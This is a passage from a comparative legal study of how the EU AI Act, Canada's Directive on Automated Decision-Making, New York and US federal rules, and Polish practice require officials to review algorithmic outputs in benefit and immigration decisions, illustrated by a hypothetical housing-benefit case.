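The authority must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. According to the preamble, it should also tell them the system's purpose and the type of decision.

Article 86 goes further when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it has harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then give him "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a caseworker has checked everything. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, which leaves solely automated decisions mainly to the GDPR.

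Mir disagrees with Kastanas and Pavlidis about the value of the right to an explanation in Article 86. Mir thinks the article presupposes that an authority can explain its systems, which limits the use of opaque learned models. He also argues that the authority must give the explanation without waiting for a request, because the legislators replaced a "right to request" with a "right to obtain". This argument is weak, since people also have a "right to obtain" their data under the GDPR, and they have to ask for it. His better argument is that an authority already has to state reasons for its decisions, and a statement that left out the software's part would be incomplete. Kastanas and Pavlidis think Article 86 is not clearly defined. They note that the Act creates no new appeal, so the value of an explanation depends on what a national court will do with it.

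It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus preamble postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems from the list, and the provision that makes those systems high-risk is postponed. An authority could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

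### A product law in a public office

Mir acknowledges that administrative lawyers have found the Act disappointing. It has no chapter on public authorities and does not settle when an authority needs a legal basis for automated decisions, whether software may exercise discretion, how officials should give reasons based on an opaque model, or who pays for any resulting damage. Mir notes that the EU could at least have answered these questions for its own institutions but did not.

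Mir points out that the high-risk duties have a narrow scope. The Act does not apply to software without inference. Most AI systems fall outside the high-risk class, and the Act contains little for them beyond some transparency rules and voluntary codes. Parliament had proposed general principles for all AI systems, including human agency and oversight, but the final text left them out. Because the Act harmonises the market, member states may not add obligations that would restrict the development of AI outside the high-risk class. Mir calls this a "regulatory shield" and considers it one of the Act's most important effects.

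He nevertheless defends the Act, with good arguments. Most of the uses on the list concern only or mainly public authorities, and they include some of the decisions that matter most to people, such as those on asylum and basic income. The Act's duties also apply whether or not the authority takes a formal decision. They apply, for example, when a dispatcher follows software's advice not to send an ambulance, even though lawyers may dispute whether that refusal is an administrative decision. This helps because duties that attach to the decision can come too late for a person whom software has already singled out.

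The best argument for the Act is that it regulates what happens before an official uses the software. National administrative law requires her to establish the facts, use her discretion and give reasons, but it rarely gives her a right to know how often the software is wrong, and it has little control over the company that designed the interface. Italy's Public Contracts Code partly fills this gap by requiring authorities to obtain the source code, but only for software used in public contracts. Under Article 14 of the Italian AI law, an official can be responsible for an output she cannot check, while the AI Act obliges someone to give her the means to check it.

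This does not answer the complaint that the Act leaves out the decision itself. Even with a perfectly designed screen, an official must turn to national law to find out whether a high score allows her to stop a payment. Mir replies that the EU could hardly have gone further within its powers over national authorities, and that member states may add to the minimum. They can ban full automation for certain decisions, exclude machine-learning models where a statute already fixes the criteria, or make authorities register systems that are not high-risk. The Act shields the makers of AI from stricter national rules, but Article 26 leaves room for such rules on the authorities that use it. This division seems sensible, but it depends on each parliament passing such rules, and most have passed very few.

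### The housing office under the Act

In version A, the model learned from the results of past investigations, so it is an AI system. The city uses it to decide whether to stop a housing benefit, a use covered by the benefits entry on the list. The exemption does not apply, even if the city describes the flag as preparation for the caseworker's decision, because the model profiles the tenant by evaluating his honesty about his income.

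The city trained the model itself, or had it trained, so it is both provider and deployer. It must design the screen so that the caseworker can tell what the probability means, see the model's known weaknesses and disregard the proposal. It must also train and support her, assess the effects on tenants' rights and register the system. If the city puts the model into use after 2 December 2027, it must do all this before the model flags its first case. If it put the model into use earlier and does not change the design, it has until the final date for public authorities to comply.

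When the official suspends payment, the tenant is entitled to learn that a model flagged his file, what part the flag played in the decision and what other factors counted. The Act does not help her decide whether a high probability is a "good ground" to doubt his declaration, or whether she should wait two weeks for the payslips.

In version B, people wrote the rule that compares the declared income with the employer's figures, and the software only applies it. The software is therefore very probably not AI, in which case the city has no duties to the caseworker or the tenant under the Act, even though the letter that stops the rent money may be identical in both versions. The result could change if the city let software learn from old cases how large the income gap must be before it raises a flag. If the caseworker in version B uses a chatbot to polish her letter, the city has to support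 her AI literacy because of the chatbot, not the flag.

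## How Canada ties oversight to the impact of the decision

Canada's federal government applies one policy to both learned models and most fixed-rule software, although the AI Act very probably leaves out the latter. The policy applies whenever a department uses software to make or support an administrative decision, and its duties increase with the harm the system could do. It combines the trigger of the human-centric model with the graded duties of the risk-tier approach.

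The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The Secretariat works for the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the government's money and staff. The directive binds departments as government policy, not as an act of parliament. It gives duties to the senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister. Caseworkers have no personal duties under the directive, but it determines whether they or the software may make the decision.

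### Which software the directive covers

The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, and it expressly includes rule-based systems. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the definition covers cases in which an officer makes the final decision but software gives her a score, a recommendation or a summary of the file. It also covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, a use that can fail both of the EU's tests.

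The Secretariat also treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The directive would therefore probably protect a person whom software had selected for a house visit, even before anyone proposed stopping their payments.

The directive covers programs that apply fixed rules unless those rules leave nothing to judgment. It does not cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age, or one that calculates costs from published prices. It does cover a program that applies criteria staff developed from their own experience. This distinction is easier to apply than the AI Act's distinction between inference and calculation, because a department can usually look up who set a threshold.

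The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to provinces or cities. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding act. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat wants departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. Software from before April 2020 is exempt until a department significantly modifies it. Under the guide, retraining a model counts as a significant modification only if it significantly affects what the model can do. The same question remains open under the AI Act.

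### From answers to a level

Before a system goes into use, the department must complete and publish an assessment with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about what the department has done to reduce them, and each answer is worth a certain number of points. The risk questions can produce up to 169 points:

- 55 for the data
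- 52 for the impact on people and the environment
- 22 for the project
- 17 for the system
- 15 for the algorithm
- 8 for the type of decision

The questions about precautions, which the Secretariat calls mitigation, are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of these (62 points), the formula takes 15% off its risk score. The score after any reduction, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III (high) covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

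Suppose a system has 90 risk points. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, the score stays at 90, which is 53% of 169, and the system is at Level III. If it earns 62, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system is at Level II. One mitigation point can therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision, as it can for any risk score from 87 to 99.

It makes sense to reward departments for precautions. But in this range, a privacy assessment or a round of consultations can remove the requirement for an official to look at an individual file, even though neither is a substitute for that review.

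The level also depends on more than the impact of the decision. A system with full marks for impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and reach only Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but one that makes grave decisions with little data and a simple algorithm can still get a low level. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when the department can't answer a risk question.

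### What each level demands

The Secretariat last revised the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The table lists the duties in the Secretariat's draft for that review, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Secretariat changed the draft before adopting it, so the final wording may differ in detail, but peer review and human involvement still depend on the impact level.

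| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Software may decide; people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | As Level I | Notice that also directs people to the published explanation | As Level III |
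| Explanation | General explanation online | Also an individual explanation with every refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Training | Basic use of the system | As Level I | Recurring, including technical aspects | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Recourse | Department tells people how to challenge the decision | As Level I | As Level I | As Level I |

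The 2023 version of the directive required a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels but said little about what that person should do. The draft added that people must review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. An official can't check accuracy without comparing the output with something else, so approving a case from a summary screen would hardly satisfy this duty.

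The draft also extended notice and training to Level I, where the 2023 text required neither. Departments would have to record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. If the records showed that officials had accepted every output for a year, their managers would at least have a reason to find out why. The individual explanation would have to cover the main factors behind the output and how officers had used it.

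The Secretariat's summary of the adopted revision, *Progress on AI in government*, lists greater transparency, stronger accountability of senior managers, and better testing and monitoring. The Secretariat also added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts to the questionnaire.

### The officers who used Chinook

Immigration cases show what Canadian judges expect of an official who has used software. Several concern Chinook, a tool that the immigration department built in Microsoft Excel to process applications for temporary residence. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's briefing *CIMM* (2024) describes Chinook as bringing together information that officers would otherwise read across several screens of the department's case system. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*,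 the department maintains that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

This answer doesn't settle whether the directive covers Chinook, because the directive isn't limited to AI and can cover software that only gives an officer information. It is debatable whether a clearer layout of existing data assists the officer's judgment.

The best-known challenge is the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a work permit to start a business installing and servicing lifts and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused it in March 2022. The refusal letter said only that the officer was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada at the end of his stay, given the purpose of his visit. Haghshenas argued that AI had made the decision through Chinook, and that no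 decision made with the tool could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case, finding on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which does not match the department's account of Chinook, but he considered the use of AI irrelevant. He reasoned that a court reviews whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and that making the use of AI decisive would "elevate process over substance". He did not refer to the directive.

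The reasonableness test comes from *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada judgment. The official's reasons must follow a coherent and rational line of analysis that the facts and the law justify, and the court must be satisfied that the reasoning "adds up". Judges do not reweigh the evidence. The standard for visa officers is low because applicants have no unqualified right to enter Canada. Brief notes are enough, and the court presumes that the officer reviewed all the evidence unless someone shows otherwise.

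The officer's notes in the case system count as part of the reasons. The officer noted that Haghshenas had projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. His plan also had no estimate for the warehouse space such a business would need, and he had not shown that the company had obtained the required licence. Justice Brown held that the officer was entitled to be sceptical.

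These notes are a better answer to the claim that software made the decision than the judge's general reasoning is. The objections are so specific to one business plan that they suggest somebody had read it. A refusal made up of standard sentences would look the same whether or not the officer had opened the file, and the presumption that she had would make it hard to prove otherwise. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU instead asked how strongly the lender relied on the score.

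An applicant who wants to prove such reliance may find that the evidence no longer exists. In *Ocran*, a 2022 study permit case, the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, and according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision Making*, the court did not decide whether this made the official record deficient. In *Mehrara*, decided in 2024, the applicants had been refused study permits and visas. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says such people are entitled to know "not much at all" about the use of AI, though it doubts that Chinook is AI.

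### Who checks the department's answers

The department that wants to use the software also completes the questionnaire about it. The Secretariat helps with the questionnaire and oversees compliance, but it does not have to approve the score. Departments need outside peer review only for systems at Level II or above, as the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms, and they select the reviewers themselves. If a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, it does not have to get the peer review that could reveal the mistake.

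Publishing the answers makes up for some of this, because anyone can read and dispute them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that organises Employment Insurance work give it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, on an older version of the questionnaire. This put the system at Level I, which at the time meant no peer review and no notice to claimants. An outsider can check whether the answers fit the description of the system, but can't easily test whether the description is true.

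Early compliance seems to have been poor. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Public Sector Decision Making* (Alexander, 2022) cites a count of only four departments or agencies that had filled in the questionnaire by early 2022, almost two years after the directive became binding. The count is weak evidence of widespread breach without knowing how many others were using software that needed an assessment.

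Departments have published more assessments since. In 2024, Public Services and Procurement Canada published one for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases, and rated the assistant Level II. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat's team regards the questionnaire as a work in progress. The questions and scoring have changed, so comparing old results with new ones is risky.

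Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The 2024 draft dropped the section on consequences and instead made the government's chief information officer responsible for monitoring how departments apply the policy.

### The housing file in Canada

Canadian cities do not have to follow the directive, so suppose a federal department pays the tenant's housing benefit. In version A, the department's model profiles tenants from personal data and is hard to explain, and a tenant it flags can lose his rent money. If the model scored half the available points in every risk area, its total would be 50%, the top of Level II. This score is only a rough guess, but Level II seems more likely than Level III, particularly if the department has taken enough precautions to earn the deduction.

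At Level II, the directive would let the software suspend payment without a caseworker. It would not give the department the legal power to do so, and the questionnaire includes a question on whether the project needs new legal authority. The department would have to announce the use of the system, consult at least one expert and explain the suspension to the tenant. At Level III, the caseworker would have to be trained in how the system works, review the flag and make the decision herself.

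Version B is probably covered too, because its software follows fixed rules but department staff used their judgment to choose the margin and the three-month period. It would score lower for its algorithm, but that area accounts for only 15 of the 169 points, so its impact level might well be the same. If parliament wrote the margin and the period into the benefits statute, the software would probably fall outside the directive because it would only be applying clear legal criteria. The tenant could then receive the same flag without the notice or explanation that the directive requires.

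If the caseworker suspends payment and the tenant goes to court, the judges will look at her reasons, whatever the impact level. Canadian law requires more procedural fairness for more significant decisions, so a tenant about to lose money he lives on can probably expect more than a visa applicant. If he wrote that his employer had paid last year's wages late, her notes should explain why that did not remove the doubt about his income.

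## How New York State and the US federal government trigger human review

In 2024 New York's legislature passed a rule requiring trained staff to be in control of any software that played a part in an agency's decisions about benefits or people's rights. Human review therefore depended on what the agency used the software for. This was a simpler trigger than Canada's, where a department adds up points to determine whether a person must make the final decision. New York repealed its rule before it took effect, but the rule described the human reviewer in more detail than most laws do. The US federal government's trigger is based on how much a decision rests on the software's output, rather than on the software's purpose.

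### The LOADinG Act as first passed

The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, passed both houses in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It barred state agencies, and anyone acting for them, from using an automated decision-making system for certain functions unless the system was "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". Any one of these functions triggered the rule:

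- It related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit, such as cash, child care, housing or unemployment support.
- It would have a material impact on the rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare of any individual in the state.
- It affected a right that a statute or constitution gives to an individual.

The definition of public assistance benefit excluded federal programmes, even those that the state administers. The first function therefore did not cover Medicaid and food stamps, two of the largest programmes that state and local staff handle. The other two functions might still have covered them, since losing medical cover plainly affects someone's welfare, but an agency could have argued that this reading would make the exclusion pointless.

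The act covered far more software than the AI Act does. It applied to any software that used algorithms to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making" and expressly included programs that apply predefined rules. It exempted calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools only if they did not materially affect anyone's rights or benefits. It had no points system and no exemption for preparatory tasks.

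An agency could buy a system for these functions only if the system was subject to the same review. It also had to assess the system's impact before using it and at least every two years after that, with tests for accuracy and discrimination. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. At least one of the people responsible for human review had to sign the assessment. This would have given reviewers a reason to learn what the tests had found, although it might also have required a caseworker to sign a report that engineers had written.

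### Who counted as a reviewer

The act defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control" of the automated decision-making process by one or more qualified individuals. The reviewers also needed power over "the decision under review", and the review had to be continued and operational. That wording fits reviewing cases as they come through better than it fits an annual audit, though it does not clearly require a person to look at every case. Because the definition refers to the process, an agency could still have argued that a small team watching the overall results was enough.

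The reviewers had to be trained to use the system and also had to understand its risks, limitations and functionality. A caseworker who had attended the training but could not tell when the model was likely to be wrong would not have qualified.

The last condition was the authority to intervene or change the decision, including by approving, denying or modifying anything the system recommended or decided.

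Critics often say that oversight laws require a reviewer to be present without providing the conditions she needs to use her judgement. Experiments on reviewers give some support to this criticism, and New York's definition partly addresses it. An agency could lawfully use the system only if its reviewers had the required knowledge, training and authority. Italy's Article 14 also requires training, but it does not clearly make using the software without training unlawful.

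The definition left out other conditions of good judgement, such as a minimum time per file and protection for an official whose override later proved wrong. Unlike the European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, it did not expressly require the reviewer to consider the facts of the case. "Review" implies some examination, but a well-trained official could have met the listed conditions while hardly looking at her files.

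### What the 2025 amendment left

Justin (2024), in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*, reported the signing as a win for the labour movement. Justin also quoted Hochul's statement that "changes were necessary", partly to clarify the disclosures about software used in employment decisions. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the new year. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2025), was ready on 8 January. According to the newsletter Byte Back, Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. The human review duty would have started only in December 2025, a year after the original signing, so no agency ever had to comply with it.

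| Subject | Act signed in December 2024 | After the February 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A condition for using or buying software for benefits and rights | Removed, along with the definition |
| Impact assessments | Before use and at least every two years, published | Removed |
| Software covered | Anything that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, including fixed rules | Tools that materially automate or replace employment decisions; for the inventory, AI that may directly affect the public |
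| Disclosure | One report to the legislature on systems already in use | Yearly list of employment tools on each agency's website; yearly public inventory of AI systems |
| Staff protection | No job losses and no transfer of present or future duties to software | No job losses and no transfer of present duties to AI, until July 2028 |

The amendment thus replaced a rule about people who depend on state decisions with one mainly about state employees, and even for them it requires only disclosure. An employee whose promotion depends on a ranking tool can learn from the agency's website that the tool exists and what it is for, but the act does not entitle her to human review of the ranking. Benefit claimants still have the inventory that the state's Office of Information Technology Services keeps, but it excludes simple rule-based programs, and the office may withhold information that would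 endanger security.

The change was easy to miss. In June 2025, the union New York State United Teachers (2025) wrote, in support of a follow-up bill, that the February law required continued human review of AI systems. The text of the amendment deletes this requirement.

### A second law and a second repeal

The follow-up bill, S.7599 in the Senate and A.8295 in the Assembly, was meant to extend the rules to local government. The version published by the New York State Assembly (2025) covered counties, cities, villages, school districts and public universities as well as the state. It restored the impact assessments and, almost word for word, the definition of meaningful human review. LegiScan's *NY S07599* records that the bill became law on 19 December 2025.

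The new law did not restore the ban on using software without review. Its section on assessments referred to tools "permitted under" an earlier section, as though that section required reviewers, but the earlier section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. A court would have had to decide whether an agency that had assessed its software but had no qualified reviewer was breaking any rule. The drafters probably copied the assessment section from the 2024 act without the ban it depended on.

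The question never reached a court. A bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) on 8 January repealed the whole article on automated decisions before it could take effect, and LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831* dates its enactment to 13 February 2026. Until July 2028, local bodies must publish lists of their employment tools "to the extent feasible", and their staff have protections like those of state employees. New York has twice enacted and repealed the same definition of human review, each time within about two months and before any agency had to apply it.

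### What still applies to New York's officials

The New York State Office of Information Technology Services' internal policy, *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), requires oversight by "appropriate staff, who make the final decisions", whenever AI helps with decisions that affect the public. It does not permit automated final decisions. For example, an agency may use AI to detect suspicious patterns that could indicate fraud and alert staff, who then act, but the system may not act against the public by itself.

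This rule is stricter than the repealed act in giving the final decision to a person, but it is weaker in other respects. It does not define "appropriate" staff, and it excludes basic automation and simple if-then programs. The office can change the policy at any time, and an agency that cannot comply may ask it for an exception. The office had updated the policy by spring 2025, and *New York state needs better oversight* (2025) describes the new version as still requiring a human overseer for AI that makes decisions affecting the public. The change of wording could matter, because overseeing a system that makes decisions can be quite different from making the final decision.

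The protection for public employees may also keep officials in charge of decisions, because it bars uses of AI that transfer state employees' current duties to an AI system. If caseworkers currently decide whether to suspend a benefit, an agency that let a model decide instead would appear to breach this rule. But the rule exists to protect caseworkers' jobs, and a claimant probably could not rely on it. An agency would also comply if caseworkers kept the task but approved every proposal without reading it.

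### The federal test of a principal basis

The federal rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. On 3 April 2025, its director told agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), to adopt AI faster and to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, merged two earlier categories, for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety, into one.

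AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, education, credit, employment and critical government services. Like the AI Act, the memorandum lists specific uses. It presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical benefits or continued eligibility, detecting fraud against government services, or setting benefit penalties. The same presumption applies to risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry and to federal hiring and dismissal.

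An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. The agency must publish a summary of each such finding, so outsiders can at least see the argument. Providers in the EU do not have to publish their arguments in full.

The memorandum does not define a "principal basis". The phrase resembles the CJEU's test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score, and it raises the same problem of proof. Under the memorandum, an official's involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact class, so an agency could not use the defence that the UK Home Office used for its visa tool. But an agency could still argue that its officers check everything so carefully that the output is only one factor among many. If the argument succeeds, the high-impact rules no longer require the agency to train those officers,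 and it might drop some of the training that made them good reviewers.

The memorandum covers any statistical model, no matter how simple it is or how little data went into it, but not systems that only follow rules written by people.

### Training, oversight and appeal

Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system and assess its impact. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects, and it must also meet three requirements that concern the people around it:

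- Operators receive sufficient and periodic training, specific to the system, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
- The agency provides human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
- A person promptly looks again at a decision made with AI if someone is harmed by it, and that person can appeal, "when appropriate".

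The training requirement covers much of what New York's repealed definition covered. The oversight requirement is far vaguer. It does not expressly require that the operator be able to reject an output, and it does not reserve the final decision for her. Review on appeal may come after the payment has stopped, and an agency may use its existing appeals process. The federal rule therefore seems to allow software to decide first and a person to review the decision later, if another law gives the agency the power to decide that way.

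Affected people can hardly enforce any of this, because the memorandum, by its own terms, governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public.

### Waivers, the deadline and published plans

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had adopted the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This sanction is stronger than those in most European laws, but the agency applies it to itself.

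The chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The second ground is more worrying because an agency with a large backlog could describe almost any slow human check as an obstacle. Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are also exempt.

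Each agency had to publish a plan for complying with M-25-21 by 30 September 2025, and must do so every two years until 2036. Most must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. These documents are the main public evidence of compliance, and the agencies write them themselves. A plan describes intentions, and an inventory can record that a system has trained operators and an appeals route. Neither has to show how often officers depart from the output or how long they spend on a case, so an agency can appear to comply while its staff approve every output. The rules may not last until 2036. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was about a year old, and a later OMB director could rewrite most of it without a vote in Congress, although a 2020 act required OMB to issue guidance of this kind.

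### Other American states

Several states have passed laws on their own agencies' use of AI, with different triggers. Montana's House Bill 178 (2025) comes closest to the first LOADinG Act because it requires a person in an "appropriate responsible position" to review certain AI decisions and recommendations. Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 (2025) relies more on disclosure when agencies use AI in decisions about citizens, and on central standards for high-risk systems. Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 requires state bodies to keep inventories of high-risk systems and follow common policies for buying and using them. Texas passed two laws in 2025. One requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and bans government social scoring. The other sets standards for systems that are a controlling factor in consequential decisions.

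### The tenant's file in New York and Washington

Suppose a New York state agency pays the tenant's housing benefit from state funds. Under the LOADinG Act as first passed, both versions of the flag would have triggered human review, because housing assistance was on the list and the act covered fixed rules as well as learned models. In version A, the caseworker would have had to understand what the model's probability meant and where the model tended to fail. In version B, she would have had to know that the comparison of incomes goes wrong when an employer pays last year's wages late. In both versions, she would have needed the power to drop the proposal. The act did not specify whether she should wait for the tenant's payslips.

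Current law treats the two versions differently. In version A, the model belongs in the state's AI inventory, state policy leaves the decision to suspend payments to staff, and the agency may not transfer the caseworker's existing task to the model before July 2028. In version B, the software is probably too simple to fall under any of these rules. A tenant whose payments stop because of a fixed rule has no right to human review under New York's legislation on automated decisions.

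If a federal agency paid the benefit, the model in version A would be presumed high-impact under M-25-21, provided that the flag was a principal basis for the suspension. The agency would have to train the caseworker on this particular model and offer the tenant a timely human review where appropriate. It could hardly deny that the flag was a principal basis if the caseworker accepted nearly every flag, but it might be able to if she called the employer and read the payslips before each decision. The memorandum would not cover version B because people wrote the rule.

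In version B, the tenant's best protection is probably much older than any rule on software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York City, the US Supreme Court held that the authorities must offer a hearing before they end payments that a person depends on to live. The decision must rest on the legal rules and the evidence presented at that hearing. Whether a temporary suspension of housing benefit requires the same hearing is debatable. If it does, the caseworker's office could not rely on the gap between the two income figures without first letting the tenant show that his employer had paid him late.

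## How officials treated the outputs in Poland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

Most oversight laws give officials the power to reject an algorithmic output, on the assumption that they will do so when it is wrong. Officials in Poland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have formally had that power. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people by the help they could get, the UK Home Office uses software to suggest action against migrants, and a Dutch city uses it to check who qualifies for welfare. All three systems follow rules that people wrote rather than rules learned from past cases.

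### How Poland scored the unemployed

A 2014 labour-market reform divided Poland's registered unemployed into three profiles. People in profile I seemed likely to find work soon and received job offers and a few other services. People in profile II could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

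The software worked out the profile from 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age, gender and education, from the person's registration, and the clerk chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. It grouped the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it. It then multiplied the two sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to recommend a profile.

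The clerk had the final choice. If she agreed with the recommendation, she had nothing more to do, but if she chose another profile, she had to justify it.

The formula was only weakly connected to the law it was meant to carry out. The statute provided for help suited to each person's needs, and a ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors for job centres to weigh but did not set their weights. A team from the labour ministry and eight job centres had already settled most of the questions and points in discussion before parliament passed the statute. The ministry then used pilot data to adjust the formula so that about 20% of people would fall into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III, and later changed these targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that nobody had done a statistical analysis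 to make the profiles reflect people's needs, or tried to estimate their chances of finding work, which the Austrian jobseeker system did calculate.

Some of the answers were legally odd. For example, the formula counted willingness to "undertake work without a contract" as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written contract. A clerk who knew employment law had good reason to distrust at least this part of the score.

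### How often Polish clerks disagreed

Clerks rarely changed the result. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics in which they overrode it in just under 1% of cases, and in another published count they accepted the automatic profile 99.4% of the time. Later research found that they corrected it in less than 4% of cases. The often-repeated figure of less than 1% is therefore sound for the early period, but "below 4%" is safer for the system as a whole.

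AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Time was short because the job centres were understaffed. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any active programme. A clerk who moved someone from profile III to profile II made that person eligible for help that the office often couldn't pay for.

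Confidence in the software does not explain the low rate of overrides, since in an official evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. They attribute this to policy and office practices, including electronic surveillance of staff. *How context matters* (2025), a later article on the same system, groups the influences on clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and contrasts this with earlier research, which had concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

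Clerks entered most of the answers themselves, so they could also choose answers that led to the profile they thought right. They did not have to justify this, and it was not counted as an override. The official override rate therefore understates how often clerks imposed their own view, although nobody knows by how much.

Offices also differed in how they used the profile. HIIG describes some clerks who treated the computer's result as final, others who treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. An average of 1% could include offices that never departed from the software and a few that did so regularly.

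The labour ministry monitored the overrides. It produced a report on the reasons for changed profiles in 2014 and further reports on profiling in 2016. But it also wanted decentralised job centres to apply the same criteria, so it had little reason to worry about a low override rate. It praised the algorithm's prompts for reducing the variation between clerks.

### The Tribunal's ruling and the repeal

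The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, sued to obtain them, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information. AlgorithmWatch notes that publication helped people understand the system and, as the ministry had feared, helped some of them game it.

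Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred profiling to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018. The Tribunal objected that parliament had left it to a minister's regulation to specify which personal data the job centres could use, instead of specifying this in the statute. The objection did not concern the clerks' overrides. Parliament could have met it by moving the list of data into the statute, without writing the formula into law.

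The Polish government chose to abolish the profiling system, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. Although clerks had signed every classification, the Supreme Audit Office had by then found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because the scoring treated women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in profile III.

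### The Home Office's recommended actions

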